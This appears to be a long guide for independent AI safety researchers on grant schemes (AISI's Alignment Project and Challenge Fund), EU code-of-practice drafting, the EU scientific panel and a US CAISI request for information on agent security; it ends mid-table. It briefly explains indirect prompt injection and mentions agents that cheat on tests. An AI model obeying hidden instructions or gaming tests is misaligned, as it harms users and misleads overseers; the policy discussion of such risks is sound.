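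AISI funds this research through grants, which carry more conditions than gifts. AISI's answers to applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), explain the main ones. Recipients report on their progress, usually in monthly calls, and submit a final report. They own any intellectual property they create, but AISI and its partners can use it free of charge. The money can cover salaries, computing, software licences, travel and some office costs, but not lobbying or training.

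### The Alignment Project step by step

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. Governments, companies and foundations contributed. Applicants could propose work on policy or international relations, provided it addressed either how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions or how to stop systems that attempt them.

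The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one funded project that comes close to governance research. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying how rules, incentives and information affect the behaviour of AI systems. For example, developers can make a system forget what it has learned about a user, which may give them a form of control they don't have over people. The team hopes to give policymakers and developers better tools for governing AI. A study of chip export controls would have been much harder to fit into the scheme.

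Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to *How to apply* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Applicants confirmed they were eligible, then completed a short expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their team's five most relevant research outputs, which could include preprints and products. This helped people who had never published in a journal. But AISI warned career changers that it was less likely to fund applicants who couldn't show they had delivered work in the field.

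AISI judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver it. Applicants had to pass all five criteria. AISI did not prefer large teams to single researchers. It gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, which matters more for someone who has no colleagues to ask what went wrong.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigned to them. Sponsors didn't provide money. They commented on the research question, methods, risks and budget, so even unsuccessful finalists received some expert supervision. A separate panel, which didn't include the sponsors, judged the full applications. AISI planned to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November.

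Applicants also had to pass due diligence. AISI checked that the organisation was legally registered, looked at its finances and considered the risk of fraud. It would not proceed with an organisation that appeared financially unstable. A company set up a month before the deadline might have had trouble at this stage because it would have had no accounts to show.

Each successful organisation then had to sign a funding agreement, whose terms AISI would not normally negotiate. AISI preferred projects to begin within about two weeks of signing, but applicants could ask for more time to recruit staff. If a team couldn't finish its project, the funders could stop paying and ask for part of the money back unless the team had a good reason.

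### Payment in arrears

AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the recipient spends its own money first, reports on the work and is then repaid. This is ordinary for a university with reserves, but it can make a grant unusable for a person living on savings.

Suppose a six-month project receives £50,000, the smallest grant, and spends about £8,300 a month. If the first payment arrives 30 days after the first monthly report, the project will have spent about £16,700 by then. If the first milestone also slips by a month, it will have spent £25,000, half the grant. A two-year project with a £1 million grant would spend about £83,000 before its first payment, even if that payment arrived on time.

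AISI could make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, depending on need, but only if the funding agreement included it. A researcher without reserves would therefore have had to mention needing an advance while preparing the full application.

The British government has offered better terms to small companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announces a scheme that pays upfront where appropriate, partly because small firms often lack cash reserves. The scheme buys research and development from start-ups, so it wouldn't suit someone who wants to write a paper. But the government could pay small research grants upfront in the same way.

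### Who could apply

The AI Security Institute gave applicants inconsistent information about eligibility. On its web page, it invited applications from researchers at any university, start-up or nonprofit, and from independent teams anywhere in the world. But the eligibility statement in its application guidance limits eligibility to academic institutions, nonprofits and for-profit companies. An earlier version of the guidance contains the same list, as does *The Alignment Project*, the institute's entry on the government's grants website. Yet both versions of the guidance also give "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's status.

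The application form was less ambiguous. It asked for the organisation's name, regulator and legal registration number, which a person working alone would not have had. Applicants also had to confirm they had authority to apply on the organisation's behalf.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) defined affiliation in its clarification document as an employment contract with the host organisation that lasts for the whole grant. Most doctoral students could join a project but not lead it, because their university doesn't employ them. If AISI shortlisted a proposal led by a student, it planned to ask the team to name an employed colleague as lead instead.

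AISI added a section of answers to the document on 13 August 2025, after a webinar for applicants. In one answer, it welcomed independent researchers and said it would usually pair them with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant. In another, it said only that it might match researchers with a host and would decide case by case.

The rules allowed an unaffiliated researcher to submit an idea but normally required an organisation to hold the grant. It is less clear whether that organisation also had to employ the researcher. The definition of affiliation suggests that it did, while the webinar answers mention only administering the grant. A host could have satisfied either reading by hiring the researcher on a fixed-term contract, since AISI allowed recipients to spend the grant on salaries.

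Unaffiliated researchers can also be misled by the word "independent" in funding announcements. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project. OpenAI used the word to mean research outside the companies that build the most advanced AI, so a Stanford professor would count as independent.

### Host organisations and fiscal sponsors

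A host organisation receives a research grant and answers to the funder for how the money is spent. Universities do this routinely for their own staff, and a fiscal sponsor can do it for an unaffiliated researcher. A sponsor that is a registered charity would probably have met AISI's definition of a nonprofit, provided it passed the financial checks.

The host takes on risks because AISI signs the agreement only with the host, pays only the host and holds it responsible for any collaborators it chooses. If a researcher stopped work halfway through, AISI could ask the host to return some of the money. The host must also record the time its staff spend on the project. The host is therefore likely to want a written plan and a contract with the researcher.

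A fiscal sponsor may not solve the problem of payment in arrears, because many sponsors pay a project only from money they have already received for it. Under AISI's terms, the sponsor would have to pay the researcher from its own reserves and wait for AISI to repay it. A researcher should ask whether the sponsor can advance two or three months of costs before discussing anything else, because if it can't, the researcher would have to find the money.

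The sponsor may also charge a fee, often a percentage of the money it handles. Rates vary, so the researcher needs a written quote before preparing a budget. If the sponsor takes 10 per cent of the grant and the research costs £90,000, the researcher must request £100,000. Requesting the cost of the research plus 10 per cent, or £99,000, would leave only £89,100 after the fee.

AISI might not cover the sponsor's whole fee. It pays for overheads such as office rent, accounting and legal support if they directly support the project. Applicants had three ways to claim these costs, but a sponsor that charges a flat percentage might have to show which services its fee pays for.

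The researcher and the host also need to agree who will own the results. AISI leaves the intellectual property with the grant recipient, which here is the host. Without a separate agreement, a researcher could leave with no right to reuse their own code. Moving the grant is also difficult. If a university researcher changed employer during a project, AISI would end its agreement with the first university.

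Unaffiliated researchers may find it easier to join someone else's application. AISI let individual consultants work on projects without being affiliated with the host, which would receive the grant and pay them. For example, a university team designing a test for deceptive AI might hire a researcher who had already built part of the software. The researcher would have less control over the project, but the university would handle the paperwork and could pay them before AISI reimbursed it.

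Starting a company is usually a poor alternative. The AI Security Institute said for-profit applicants might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the company, and someone who wants a year to write two papers has nothing to offer an investor.

AISI has good reasons to prefer an organisation, since it is spending public money and can recover £200,000 more easily from a university than from an individual who has already spent it. These reasons are weaker for small grants, because a funder that pays an individual £10,000 in instalments can lose only a little at a time. AISI's minimum of £50,000 makes such an arrangement harder and is more than many individual projects need. At the £1,000 a week that GovAI pays its London fellows, £50,000 would support one person for 50 weeks.

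### Results of the first round

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its announcement of the awards. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. No more than about one in eight reached the shortlist, but 59 per cent of shortlisted proposals received a grant.

The overall rate is about fifteen times that of GovAI's seasonal fellowship, but the comparison is misleading because GovAI's fellowship is open to people just entering the field, while many of AISI's applicants were probably established researchers whose universities helped them apply. An unaffiliated researcher's chances may have been well below 7.5 per cent.

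The British government reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) that the 60 successful projects came from eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 other countries received nothing. This may be because most of the 34 sent very few applications, but AISI hasn't published the number from each country.

The total funding available had grown from £15 million at the launch to £27 million when AISI announced the awards in February 2026. AISI later said it had awarded the £27 million to "over 60" projects, an average of about £450,000 each. That is about nine times the minimum grant, which suggests that the typical award paid for a team.

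It is unclear whether any award went to an unaffiliated researcher. AISI counted the institutions that applied but did not say how many applicants had no institution. It described three projects in detail. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other two belong to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

A full list of winners might not show whether any unaffiliated researchers received grants. If AISI paired one with a university, the award could appear under the university's name. For an earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, AISI listed each project's leaders beside their organisation, which doesn't distinguish a permanent professor from someone the university hired for the project.

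### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in March 2025, had stricter eligibility rules. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* invites researchers at eligible universities and nonprofits in any country to apply. It doesn't offer to find a host institution for other researchers.

| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more | £50,000 to £200,000 |
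| Subject | AI alignment and control | AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse |
| Eligible organisations | Academic institutions, nonprofits and companies | Academic institutions and nonprofits |
| Researchers without an organisation | AISI would usually pair them with a host | No offer of a host in the call |
| Payment | Monthly in arrears | Monthly in arrears or at the end of the project |

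The Challenge Fund covered a wider range of subjects, so it could have suited a governance researcher whose work had little to do with alignment. Its maximum grant was also smaller, and closer to what one or two people might need. But researchers had to have a post at a university or nonprofit before applying.

Payment could take even longer than under the Alignment Project. AISI promised monthly payments on its own website, but the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, on the government's grants website, says that payment comes after the project ends and AISI approves the final report. Unless AISI agreed to pay in stages, the host of a £50,000 project would have to advance the full amount.

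The two pages also give different waiting times. AISI's own page allows up to four weeks for each of its two decisions, and the government page allows 12 weeks for each. On the slower timetable, an applicant could wait almost six months, plus the time spent writing the full proposal. Few researchers without a salary could stay available that long.

### Grants in late 2026

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closed. In February 2026 the British government expected a second round that summer, and the institute's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same information. By August, however, the institute had told researchers on the scheme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer more academic grants.

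The Systemic Safety Grants, which funded 20 projects, have also closed. As of late October 2026, AISI does not appear to have announced another call for outside researchers. The Challenge Fund's published timetable dates from 2025, so prospective applicants may need to ask AISI whether the fund still accepts applications.

In October 2026, the government planned to invest another £120 million in AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't mention grants for outside researchers, and AISI could spend the money on its own staff and model testing.

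AISI's reference to academic grants suggests that the next call may resemble the Challenge Fund more than the Alignment Project. An unaffiliated researcher hoping to apply should look for a host now, because the Alignment Project's call was open for only six weeks. A university team already working on a similar question is a good place to start. It can judge the idea, may have a research office to handle the application, and could include the researcher as a paid consultant if it can't offer a job.

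## Government drafting open to outsiders: the EU code of practice and US requests for comment

Governments sometimes let outsiders contribute to rules and guidance before officials finish them. An unaffiliated researcher usually needs no host organisation to take part, because there is no grant to administer. The European Union accepted individual experts into the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and US agencies publish questions that anyone can answer. Both processes are much easier to enter than a fellowship, but it is hard to tell whether a contribution made any difference.

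The EU code explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU AI Act. All these developers need a copyright policy, and most must document their models. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The code is voluntary, but Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised less administrative work and more legal certainty to companies that follow it. A few words in the code can therefore affect how the largest developers test their models.

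### Who could join the drafting

The EU AI Office accepted applications for less than four weeks, from 30 July to 25 August 2024, during the summer holidays. The conditions in its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) depended on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | Other evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose AI model | Existing or planned operations | That it meets the Act's definition of a provider |
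| Other company or industry association | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the code |
| Civil society or rightsholder organisation | An office or other presence | A legitimate interest, and that it represents an affected group |
| Academic or other independent expert | None | Expertise in the subject of at least one working group |

Organisations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU policy. Individual experts took part in their own name, even if employed. They could show their expertise through publications, degrees, awards, or participation in research projects or programmes. A researcher in Brazil with a good paper on AI evaluations could therefore apply alone, even though a Brazilian campaign group with no presence in the EU was ineligible. Someone without a degree in the subject could have used a report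 from SPAR or AI Safety Camp as evidence, though the AI Office decided whether it was enough.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to help draft the EU code of practice, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation in drafting the first General-Purpose* (2024). This total doesn't show how many people applied on their own. The Commission later counted nearly 1,000 participants at the opening meeting on 30 September, so the AI Office does not seem to have turned many applicants away.

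Participants joined one or more of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risks, the third with reducing those risks, and the fourth with risk management inside companies. Most AI safety researchers would have fitted best in the second or third. Participants were unpaid, but because the meetings were online, they needed little except time to take part.

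The AI Office also appointed 13 experts to chair the groups and write the text. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, but had to show that they knew the subject, could manage a large discussion and had no financial or other interest that might affect their judgement. The AI Office expected them to work every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and didn't pay them either. An employer may let staff do this during working hours, as GovAI presumably did when its director of policy and research served as a vice-chair. A researcher living on savings would have found the work much harder to afford.

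### How the text changed

The chairs based the first draft on a public consultation and a workshop with AI developers. The consultation was open to anyone interested in the code and, according to the European Commission, received almost 430 submissions. After each draft, participants could comment at a working group meeting or in writing.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
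|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | | |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission, and published the second draft three weeks after the deadline. If each submission took an hour to read and consider, an equal share would have taken each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs about 27 hours. They also had to agree on changes and rewrite the text, and most had other jobs. A long essay on AI risk was therefore unlikely to get a careful reading, and a comment that named one measure, supplied replacement wording and gave a reason in two sentences had a better chance.

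The treatment of discrimination shows how much a provision could change between drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, as did the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For example, an AI model that many employers use to screen job applications might reject qualified people from one ethnic group across a whole industry. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs moved discrimination from the risks that developers must always assess to a list of others they might consider.

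The final code kept this approach. Developers of models with systemic risk must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is no longer on the mandatory list, though a developer could still decide that discrimination by its model qualifies as a systemic risk.

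It is much harder to establish whose comments led to this change. Companies had objected to the earlier text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta wrote the paper in early 2025, before the third draft, so the timing is consistent with industry influence. However, general criticism of the draft doesn't show that Meta or any other company persuaded the chairs to move discrimination.

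The chairs could also have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. A participant with no connection to industry could have made this argument. Others could reply that the definition also covers serious harm to fundamental rights, and that a model used by thousands of employers can do such harm on an unusual scale. Both readings are plausible, and neither is evidence of who influenced the decision.

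The AI Office asked the chairs to combine the comments into a new draft, but its call did not require them to record which comment led to which change. Like the AI Standards Lab, other participants therefore have difficulty proving what they contributed. Those who want better evidence can keep their submissions and, after publication, ask a chair whether a particular point was useful.

### The complaint about company access

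In each round of drafting, the AI Office invited AI developers, but not independent experts, to separate workshops with the chairs in addition to the working group meetings. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had structural advantages and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025).

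In a related complaint in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. This charge is more serious than a complaint that the workshops existed, because the AI Office had announced the workshops in its original call and opened them to every eligible developer, so everyone knew about that advantage before joining.

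The European Commission answered that developers are the code's main addressees under Article 56 of the AI Act, so it let them discuss the text directly with the chairs, in addition to the meetings with everyone else. The AI Office had also promised to make the workshops more transparent, for example by sharing minutes with all participants. Dawn reported that when the Commission published the final code, EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had weakened it.

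The Commission had a practical reason to consult the companies, since they know what their own staff can test and how long it takes. The main developers would have had influence even without extra meetings, because a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it. The AI Office planned to let developers say at the closing meeting whether they expected to use the code. Independent experts could not make a comparable threat. The workshops increased this imbalance, but giving every participant the same number of meetings would only partly have corrected it.

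The campaigners also objected to the consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting. The two groups planned to complain about the consultancies' conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). By their account in Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they went to the Ombudsman after the Commission failed to respond to their concerns. This matters to someone working alone because a contractor that sorts or summarises comments can affect which ones the chairs notice.

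If the workshop minutes showed a company arguing that a test was too expensive, an unaffiliated participant who had run a similar test could have sent the chairs its actual cost. Few other participants would have had this information, and the chairs could have used it without having to decide whom to trust.

The AI Office has continued to issue open calls. The European Commission accepted expressions of interest for a separate code on transparency about AI-generated content until 9 October 2025, and planned about ten months of drafting. In 2026 it invited individuals as well as organisations to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, provisionally scheduled for 15 July. Researchers who missed the original code can still watch for calls on the AI Office's news page, but they need to have evidence of their expertise ready because calls are often open only briefly.

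### The scientific panel of independent experts

The EU has a smaller, more selective group of outside advisers, a scientific panel whose 60 members advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI. They can help develop evaluations, advise on which models pose systemic risks, and formally alert the AI Office to a danger. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and the possibility that AI systems will repeatedly improve themselves.

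The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires members to be independent, which means they may not work for or have a contract with any provider of an AI system or general-purpose AI model. The rule applies when they apply and throughout their two-year term. A university professor can therefore count as independent, but the rule excludes self-employed researchers who test models for an AI company under contract. Many unaffiliated safety researchers take such contracts for income and would have to give them up before applying.

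A past job with a provider doesn't automatically exclude anyone. Candidates must declare relevant jobs, consultancy work and research support from the previous five years, along with significant current investments. The Commission then considers whether these could affect their impartiality and publishes the declarations of the people it selects.

Candidates need a doctorate in a relevant subject or equivalent experience. They also need professional experience, evidence that their research has had scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, cyberattacks, deceptive behaviour in AI models and ways to measure the computing power used for training. Accepting equivalent experience helps people who learned outside a university, but the requirement for scientific impact rules out most newcomers. Applicants had to submit only a letter of up to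 two pages, a CV and the declaration of interests.

Nationality affects a candidate's chances considerably. At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for the rest of the world. The published list has 11 people of other nationalities, including two from Britain and two from the United States. The Commission also aimed for one to three people from each eligible European country. A qualified candidate from a small member state therefore had a much better chance than an equally qualified American. Between equally good candidates, the Commission preferred the under-represented gender.

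Most panel members work at universities. The rest belong to public-sector, independent research or civil society organisations, so the Commission's description includes nobody who works entirely alone. Miles Brundage, who wrote for the Institute for Progress's collection, is a member, but he was well known before his selection. Markus Anderljung of GovAI also joined the panel after helping to draft the code.

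Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members receive travel expenses but no salary, and they are paid only when the AI Office requests a piece of work and the panel's secretariat appoints them to do it. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave. Everyone else can offer evidence if the panel holds a public hearing on their subject.

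The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, depends more on nomination. More than 30 countries and international organisations chose representatives for its expert advisory panel, whereas people could apply to the EU panel themselves. The report lists its civil society reviewers by organisation, so an unaffiliated researcher who helped with such a review might get no visible credit. To take part, they would probably need to find an organisation that had received a draft and offer to check the chapter they know best.

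### Answering a US request for information

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives outsiders a simpler task. It can gather evidence by publishing a request for information that anyone can answer. On 8 January 2026, CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask about the security of AI agents, which are systems that can plan and take actions with little human help.

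CAISI asked 24 main questions and marked nine as priorities for people with limited time.

| Subject | Example of what CAISI asked | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Which threats to agents differ from those to ordinary software? | 2 of 5 |
| Security practices | Which controls work, and how mature are they? | 2 of 5 |
| Assessment | How can developers find weaknesses and detect incidents? | 2 of 4 |
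| Where agents operate | How can people limit, monitor or undo an agent's actions? | 3 of 5 |
| Other matters | Where should research and government help concentrate? | None of 5 |

Much of the request concerned deliberate attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. But CAISI also asked about models that pursue the wrong objective without being attacked, which made the request suitable for many AI safety researchers. Someone who had found that an agent cheats on tests, for example, could describe the experiment and explain how a developer might detect the same behaviour before release.

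CAISI asked for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations based on experience, and said every response should identify the questions it answers. It didn't want general comments on chatbots or on criminals using agents to carry out cyberattacks. These instructions help unaffiliated researchers, who can answer one of the 24 questions well and skip the rest.

To file a comment, people entered the number NIST-2025-0035 on regulations.gov, clicked the comment button, filled in the form, and typed or attached their response. CAISI did not require commenters to have an employer, a qualification or US citizenship. It would not accept comments by email or post, and the deadline was 9 March, 60 days after publication. Commenters had to attach any research that wasn't widely available. CAISI planned to post relevant comments without removing anything, so a researcher who had found an unfixed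 security flaw needed to leave out details an attacker could use.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, found more than 80 substantive comments. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, put the total at over 500 submissions. The two figures are compatible, since the comments that Wallsten and Oh Lam link to are numbered as high as 532. If both are right, only about one submission in six seemed substantive to them. They don't explain how they decided, and a short comment from an individual may have been useful to CAISI even if it didn't interest their readers.

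The filers Wallsten and Oh Lam list include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, CSET, trade associations and university research groups, but nobody who appears as a private individual. Among the less familiar names is JACS, an open-source project for signing the messages that agents send, so that the recipient can check who sent them and whether anyone has changed them. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe its proposal alongside those of much larger organisations, so a specific technical contribution can evidently attract notice even when the filer isn't well known.

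Princeton researchers argued in a comment that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the lower figure means one failure a day on average, and the higher one means a failure about every 100 days. Precise figures like these help an official more than a statement that agents should be "highly reliable", because the official could use them to decide how long a test needs to run.

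In May, about ten weeks after the deadline, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage people from using agents. Commenters also agreed that existing cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need to change. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

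The summary is good evidence that CAISI's staff read the responses. Peter Cihon, who co-wrote it, was also the contact for questions about the request, so commenters could have known in advance the name of someone who would work on their responses. But the summary covers views that many respondents shared, so it is poor evidence of any one person's influence. An unusual and correct point from a single researcher might affect CAISI's later work more than it affects the summary.

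NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that it often becomes hard to ignore. A court may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was careless, the government may require it in contracts, and an insurer may use it to set prices. A researcher whose comment corrects a bad test early could therefore affect many companies.

### Whether individual comments change decisions

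CAISI had no duty to answer each response, because it was collecting information and had not proposed a binding rule. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it normally has to publish the text, consider the comments and respond to the significant ones. Courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important objection. Proposed rules are easier to study than requests for information, because researchers can compare the text before and after the public commented.

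*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. For each rule, it compared what commenters had asked for with the change between the proposed and final versions. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules, but found no such influence for other commenters. Business influence was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

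This is discouraging for people who comment on their own, but it doesn't show that their comments are useless. The non-business group included other commenters besides private individuals, so the result doesn't measure what an expert working alone can achieve. Businesses may also have sent more detailed information about costs and technical problems, which could explain part of the difference. The study covers binding rules from before agencies moved most commenting online, whereas a request for information comes earlier in the process, when officials may not yet have a position to defend.

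The result still suggests that one more opinion from an individual is unlikely to change a decision. A comment is more worth a researcher's time when they have findings that businesses lack or have no reason to disclose, such as a test that commercial agents regularly fail. If they have already done the research, answering one or two of an agency's questions might take a weekend. The comment stays on a public website under their name, where a possible mentor or employer can read it even if the agency didn't use it.

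## One researcher's project without an institution

A US agency that asks for comments supplies the questions and a deadline, but someone who starts a research project alone has to find a question that matters and may have no way of learning who else is working on it. In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, Anaeli V. (2026) describes how she prepared a study before discovering that an organisation was already doing almost the same one. She published her account in February on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

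### A question that someone was already studying

Anaeli V. had a background in policy and international relations and was in the final months of a contract job. Many people in the movement advise newcomers to find a project that needs doing and start on it, instead of applying for jobs. The project should give them skills, contacts and something to show an employer. She read the project descriptions of SPAR and another fellowship programme, FIG, and wrote to the researchers whose work was closest to her background to ask about gaps in the field and related projects she could do independently.

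The researchers were willing to help. She eventually found a list of research questions and chose one on the governance of AI and biosecurity. She defined the scope, mapped the relevant regulations and consulted several experts. By the time she had decided how to organise the research, she had learned that someone at another organisation was working on a nearly identical topic. That work was unpublished, and the experts hadn't known about it either.

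She doesn't blame the experts, because each knew their own projects but nobody could see the whole field. Salaried researchers learn about unpublished work from colleagues, conferences and early drafts, but an outsider may miss it even after a few friendly conversations. The advice to start working also assumes that people can afford weeks of unpaid research, and many who are changing careers can't.

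She had a better experience with a project in global health, where she found a partner organisation that knew how it would use her results. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests asking who would use a study before deciding how to do it.

### Project lists and rejected applicants

Public lists of research questions help newcomers, but they also lead several people to the same question. If ten people each choose at random from a list of twenty, each person has about a 37 per cent chance (1 − (19/20)⁹) of picking the same question as someone else. The real chance is probably higher, because some questions are more attractive than others.

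Anaeli V. proposes that anyone who takes a question from a list should add a dated comment. Later readers could then ask whether the work is continuing and whether they could join, and the busy researcher who wrote the list would not have to maintain it. Another forum user suggested asking for a short update every three weeks and treating the project as abandoned if none appears. Anaeli V. also wants fellowships to keep summaries of open questions up to date.

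The comments would reduce duplication among outsiders, but they might not have prevented her own case, because the person at the organisation would also have had to use the list and leave a comment. Institutions would have to take part too. They could publish the title of each study in progress and a contact address without revealing findings. In biosecurity, though, even a title can sometimes draw attention to a weakness, so some studies would have to stay off the list.

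She also proposes connecting people whom fellowships have rejected. If 2 per cent of the more than 5,500 people IAPS rejected in 2025 had agreed to share their contact details, they could have formed about 27 teams of four. A fellowship could ask for consent on its application form, as the other forum user suggested, and introduce people with similar interests.

A team still needs someone to lead it. Anaeli V. mentions fellowship teams that organisers encouraged to continue after their leader dropped out, but acknowledges that those teams already had a project and a timetable. AI Safety Camp chooses project leads before they recruit anyone. A fellowship that introduced rejected applicants to each other could do the same by first asking who had a plan.

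### Whether duplicated work is wasted

Aaron Scher, who was reviewing applications for AI governance research jobs at the time, replied to Anaeli V. that duplication matters less than she feared. He wanted to know whether an applicant had done relevant work successfully. A similar paper published at the same time would not count much against applicants as long as they had contributed something new and hadn't copied. He also thought separate teams often improve the overall quality of research on a question because they notice different things. He was hesitant about more coordination between organisations because AI governance already seemed to him to have more of it than most academic fields.

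Anaeli V. answered that she had done only preparatory work, and that her study would not have been meaningfully different from the organisation's. Her reply is fair because the value of parallel work depends on the question. If two teams separately estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, officials can learn from a large difference in the results that the answer is uncertain. But two teams listing the same country's regulations should produce the same list. She might still have offered her map to the organisation, or extended it to countries that its study left out.

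Scher's comments on hiring are more encouraging for people who work alone. He judges research by its quality, regardless of where the applicant did it, and considers a good single-author paper an especially strong sign of ability. An employer can credit all of that paper to one person, whereas it is hard to tell what one of 33 authors contributed. A co-authored paper is useful for reaching readers, but a researcher who wants a job should also try to write at least one good piece alone.

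Anaeli V. also said that fellowships often expect earlier work, which many applicants need mentoring to produce. Scher pointed out that earlier work doesn't have to be about AI, since universities train far more researchers than this field does. He also recommended short projects such as Apart's sprints, because several weeks seemed to him a long time to work before getting any feedback.

### How to ask for feedback

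In Scher's experience, junior people who ask him about a project have usually spent less than half an hour on it, and the idea is too vague for him to judge. He suggested that they first spend a couple of hours surveying the relevant literature, writing a detailed plan and doing a little work to find out whether the project is feasible. He wasn't sure whether this was asking too much, but noted that these steps are useful even for someone who never sends the request.

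A vague request might read:

> I'm interested in AI and biosecurity. Would a paper on regulating AI-designed DNA be useful, and do you have any advice?

The recipient would have to invent the project before commenting on it. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

> I want to find out how many companies that make DNA to order ask customers whether they used AI to design it. I read the six studies of DNA screening that seemed closest, and none covers this. I plan to check the public order forms and screening policies of 30 suppliers in Britain and Germany, which should take four weeks. My main worry was that suppliers don't publish these documents, so I checked ten companies and found them at seven. Do you know anyone already doing this? If not, would the result affect a decision you are working on? I've attached a two-page plan.

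The recipient can answer in two sentences, and may notice a missing study or know that suppliers ask this question by telephone. Checking ten companies might take an hour, and it tests the step most likely to ruin the project. If the researcher had found documents at only one company, they could have changed the plan before spending a month on it.

The researcher found usable documents at seven of the ten companies, but ten is a small sample. If the companies were chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, so the full study might find usable documents at as few as ten of the 30 suppliers. The plan should include a fallback, such as writing to the companies that publish nothing.

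Anaeli V. consulted several experts, and none knew about the other study. Research managers oversee many unpublished projects, so emailing one at each of the institutions most likely to be doing similar work may reveal more than consulting another specialist.

### Grants that a person can hold

AISI normally required an organisation to hold its grants, but some philanthropic funders pay individuals directly, without a host or fiscal sponsor. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers small *Rapid Grants* and larger *Career Transition Grants*. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for study and periods of career exploration. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* supports new projects and, according to Giving What We Can, opened in August 2026.

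| Grant | Usual size | What it pays for | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
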